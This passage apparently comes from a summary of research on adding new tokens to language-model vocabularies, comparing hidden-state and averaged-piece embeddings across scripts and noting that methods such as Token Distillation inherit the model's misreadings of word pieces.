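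They used the intermediate units as new tokens. This added two to three times as many tokens as whole words alone and shortened text considerably in languages such as Burmese, which current tokenizers split into very many pieces. Embeddings from hidden states worked best for most languages with non-Latin scripts, while averaging the pieces' embeddings worked better for those in the Latin alphabet. The hidden-state embeddings worked poorly for languages that the model does not officially support, such as Amharic, probably because the model had learned too little of them to assemble their words well.

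The same limit applies to unseen words in any language. Kaplan and colleagues' method leaves out words that the model cannot reproduce from a single hidden state. Token Distillation can create a token for any string, but it copies the model's existing interpretation of the pieces, including any mistakes. If a model derives the wrong meaning for "slopaganda" from the pieces slop + ag + anda, the new token will have that wrong meaning too.
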